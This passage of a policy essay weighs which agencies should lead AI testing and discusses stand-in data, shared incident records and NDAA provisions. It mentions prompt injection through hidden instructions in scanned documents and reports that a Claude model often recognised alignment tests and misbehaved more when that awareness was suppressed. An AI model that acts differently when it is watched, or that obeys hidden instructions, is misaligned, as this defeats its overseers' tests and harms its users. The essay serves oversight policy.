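| What would publication give away? | Very little | Attacks that still work | The tasks, which developers could train for | The patterns that fool the software |
| Lead | NIST | CAISI | The NSA | The service's own test agency |
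| Partner | Universities and the users | Developers, universities and the NSA | CAISI and an outside assessor | University researchers |
| Published | Methods, code and most results | Defences at once, attacks after repair | The rules of the review and a broad result | The method and the type of failure |

Error gaps are the easiest case for open civilian work, because publishing the methods helps almost nobody do harm. But military testers should lead, using NIST's method, when the people concerned live where an army expects to fight, since only the armed forces are likely to have suitable video of the area.

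NIST also might not do this work under an administration hostile to much of the language of fairness. A privately funded group of universities could lead instead. It would be freer to choose its questions, but government agencies could more easily ignore its results.

There are good reasons for developers to build the defences against prompt injection. They see the most attacks, only they can retrain their models, and a company whose assistant follows strangers' instructions will lose customers. But customers still need somebody else to compare those defences, since each company will naturally test against the attacks it has already thought of. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek's agents with American ones is an example of what a common test can do, though its small budget means it would have to rely on others for most of the research.

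The NSA is a third candidate, and Congress has already assigned it some of this work. According to Legis1, which summarises legislation, Section 6601 of the FY2026 defence authorisation act requires the agency's director to write guidance on protecting AI systems. A company could follow that guidance and have CAISI test whether the protections work.

The cyber benchmark is the hardest to assign. Hospitals, banks and power companies would suffer much of the damage from a model that is good at hacking, so civilian agencies have a reason to help choose the threshold. A reader who worries more about how the NSA itself might use such a model would have CAISI lead and the NSA contribute a classified test, much as the 2024 memorandum did.

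The disagreement depends largely on how often secret knowledge changes the verdict on a model. Officials could estimate this by running an open test and the NSA's classified test on the same 20 models. If the verdicts differed for eight models, secret knowledge would clearly matter. If they differed for only one, CAISI could test every model and refer those near the threshold to the NSA. But 20 is a small sample, so even then officials could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate of differing verdicts was below about 22 per cent.

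Few people would give a university the lead in testing software against an enemy's camouflage, but they are more likely to disagree about which results to publish. Someone concerned about civilian deaths might want to see the error rate for each type of civilian vehicle. The army could reply that an enemy who learns the software never flags ambulances will hide launchers in them. A reasonable compromise is to publish how often the software wrongly flags civilian vehicles overall, and to show the breakdown by vehicle type to an oversight committee with security clearances.

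### Moving results between sectors

Each assignment in the table depends on a partner seeing enough of the work to contribute. Unclassified stand-in data can make this possible. For example, photographs of ordinary lorries painted in invented patterns can replace secret pictures of enemy launchers. Civilian researchers can then work on the problem without a clearance and publish what they find.

Stand-in data fails when it leaves out what makes the real case difficult. Model A might find 92 per cent of the vehicles in the stand-in pictures but only 60 per cent in the secret ones, while model B finds 85 and 80 per cent. An army that relied on the stand-in pictures would wrongly buy model A. Testers can guard against this by running several models on both sets and comparing the rankings, and they would have to repeat the comparison when the enemy changes its methods. They also have to choose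 the stand-in pictures carefully, because the enemy could infer what the army is worried about from a set full of one kind of lorry in snow.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the material as artificial. CNAS reports that in some alignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it linked to this awareness. This matters less when testing whether a model can recognise lorries than when testing whether an agent obeys a hidden instruction, because an invented document may look too much like a trap.

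Another way is to give some civilian scientists clearances. A CAISI employee who has read the NSA's results can add a new kind of attack to CAISI's own tests without describing the original. This works only while the agency is willing to share, and if the scientist is also supposed to question that agency's benchmark, the agency can respond to awkward questions by showing less. The scientist also cannot explain the change to colleagues without clearances, so they have to accept it on trust and may drop it when the scientist leaves.

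Two-tier reports put the full findings in a classified version and a summary in a public one. Whoever writes the summary can make it too vague to use. A hospital can't act on "The model showed some vulnerability to manipulation," for example. A useful summary would state, without revealing a mission, that instructions hidden in scanned documents succeeded in about one test in five and that stripping out invisible text stopped most of them. Someone with no stake in the programme, such as an auditor from GAO, should read both versions and confirm that they agree.

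Shared incident records would bring together failures that each user sees too rarely to recognise. If a fault affects one document in 10,000 and a hospital processes 5,000 a month, the hospital has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no failures that month. Twenty such organisations together would expect ten failures a month, enough for somebody to notice that they all involved the same version of a model.

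The armed forces have learned from incidents before. According to CNAS, a software timing error in 1991 caused a Patriot missile battery to miss an incoming missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Engineers can trace such faults through the rules in conventional software, but a neural network has no such rules, so a useful incident record has to include the model's version, its settings and the input that caused the failure, or at least a harmless input that causes the same failure.

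These records fail when people do not report incidents, or when they describe the same fault in different words. Military users may also leave out so much that nobody can tell whether their incident matches a civilian one. According to Vincent, the Senate bill of October 2026 would require large AI contractors to report incidents to the Pentagon and would have the secretary of defense write voluntary guidance for them. That guidance could set a common format.

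### What Congress has assigned

Congress could settle some of these questions in the defence authorisation act for the 2027 financial year, but the act was not law as of 9 December 2026. On 8 December, the House and Senate introduced different versions of the $1.15 trillion bill after failing to agree on a compromise. Politico called the move "unprecedented" (quoted in Political Wire, *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels*, 2026), and it was unclear how the two chambers would reconcile the bills. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) called its text "negotiated language", but neither version is binding unless both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law. Neither version would formally rename the Department of Defense the Department of War (Cole, *Competing defense bills emerge*, 2026).

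In the House version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), no section heading in the title on research and testing mentions NIST, CAISI or frontier models. Section 217 covers a test and evaluation repository and regional test hubs under the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center. The repository could help military programmes reuse one another's results, and might help civilian testers if they could see some of it. Section 212 covers the deputy directors of the operational test office and the availability of its annual reports. Section 234 covers a pilot programme for tools that automatically check the security of data in AI systems.

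Other parts of the bill could still assign AI work. The 2026 act put its subtitle on AI in the title on cyberspace (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The House's new bill also has a separate division for the intelligence agencies. An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and an update of the policy on autonomous systems. A committee amendment asked for a report on the Pentagon's plan for the AI institute that the 2026 act provided for. Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) interprets the July versions of the bill as partly an attempt by Congress to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

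The FY2026 NDAA is the best guide to what Congress wants until a new act passes, and it gives most of the work to defence institutions. The law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a task force that will create isolated computing environments where the Pentagon can experiment with AI and train it. A committee of senior Pentagon officials will draft policy on evaluating advanced AI and limiting its risks, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The Pentagon's new team for assessing AI models must end by 2030, as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* notes, so someone else will then have to keep its test framework up to date.
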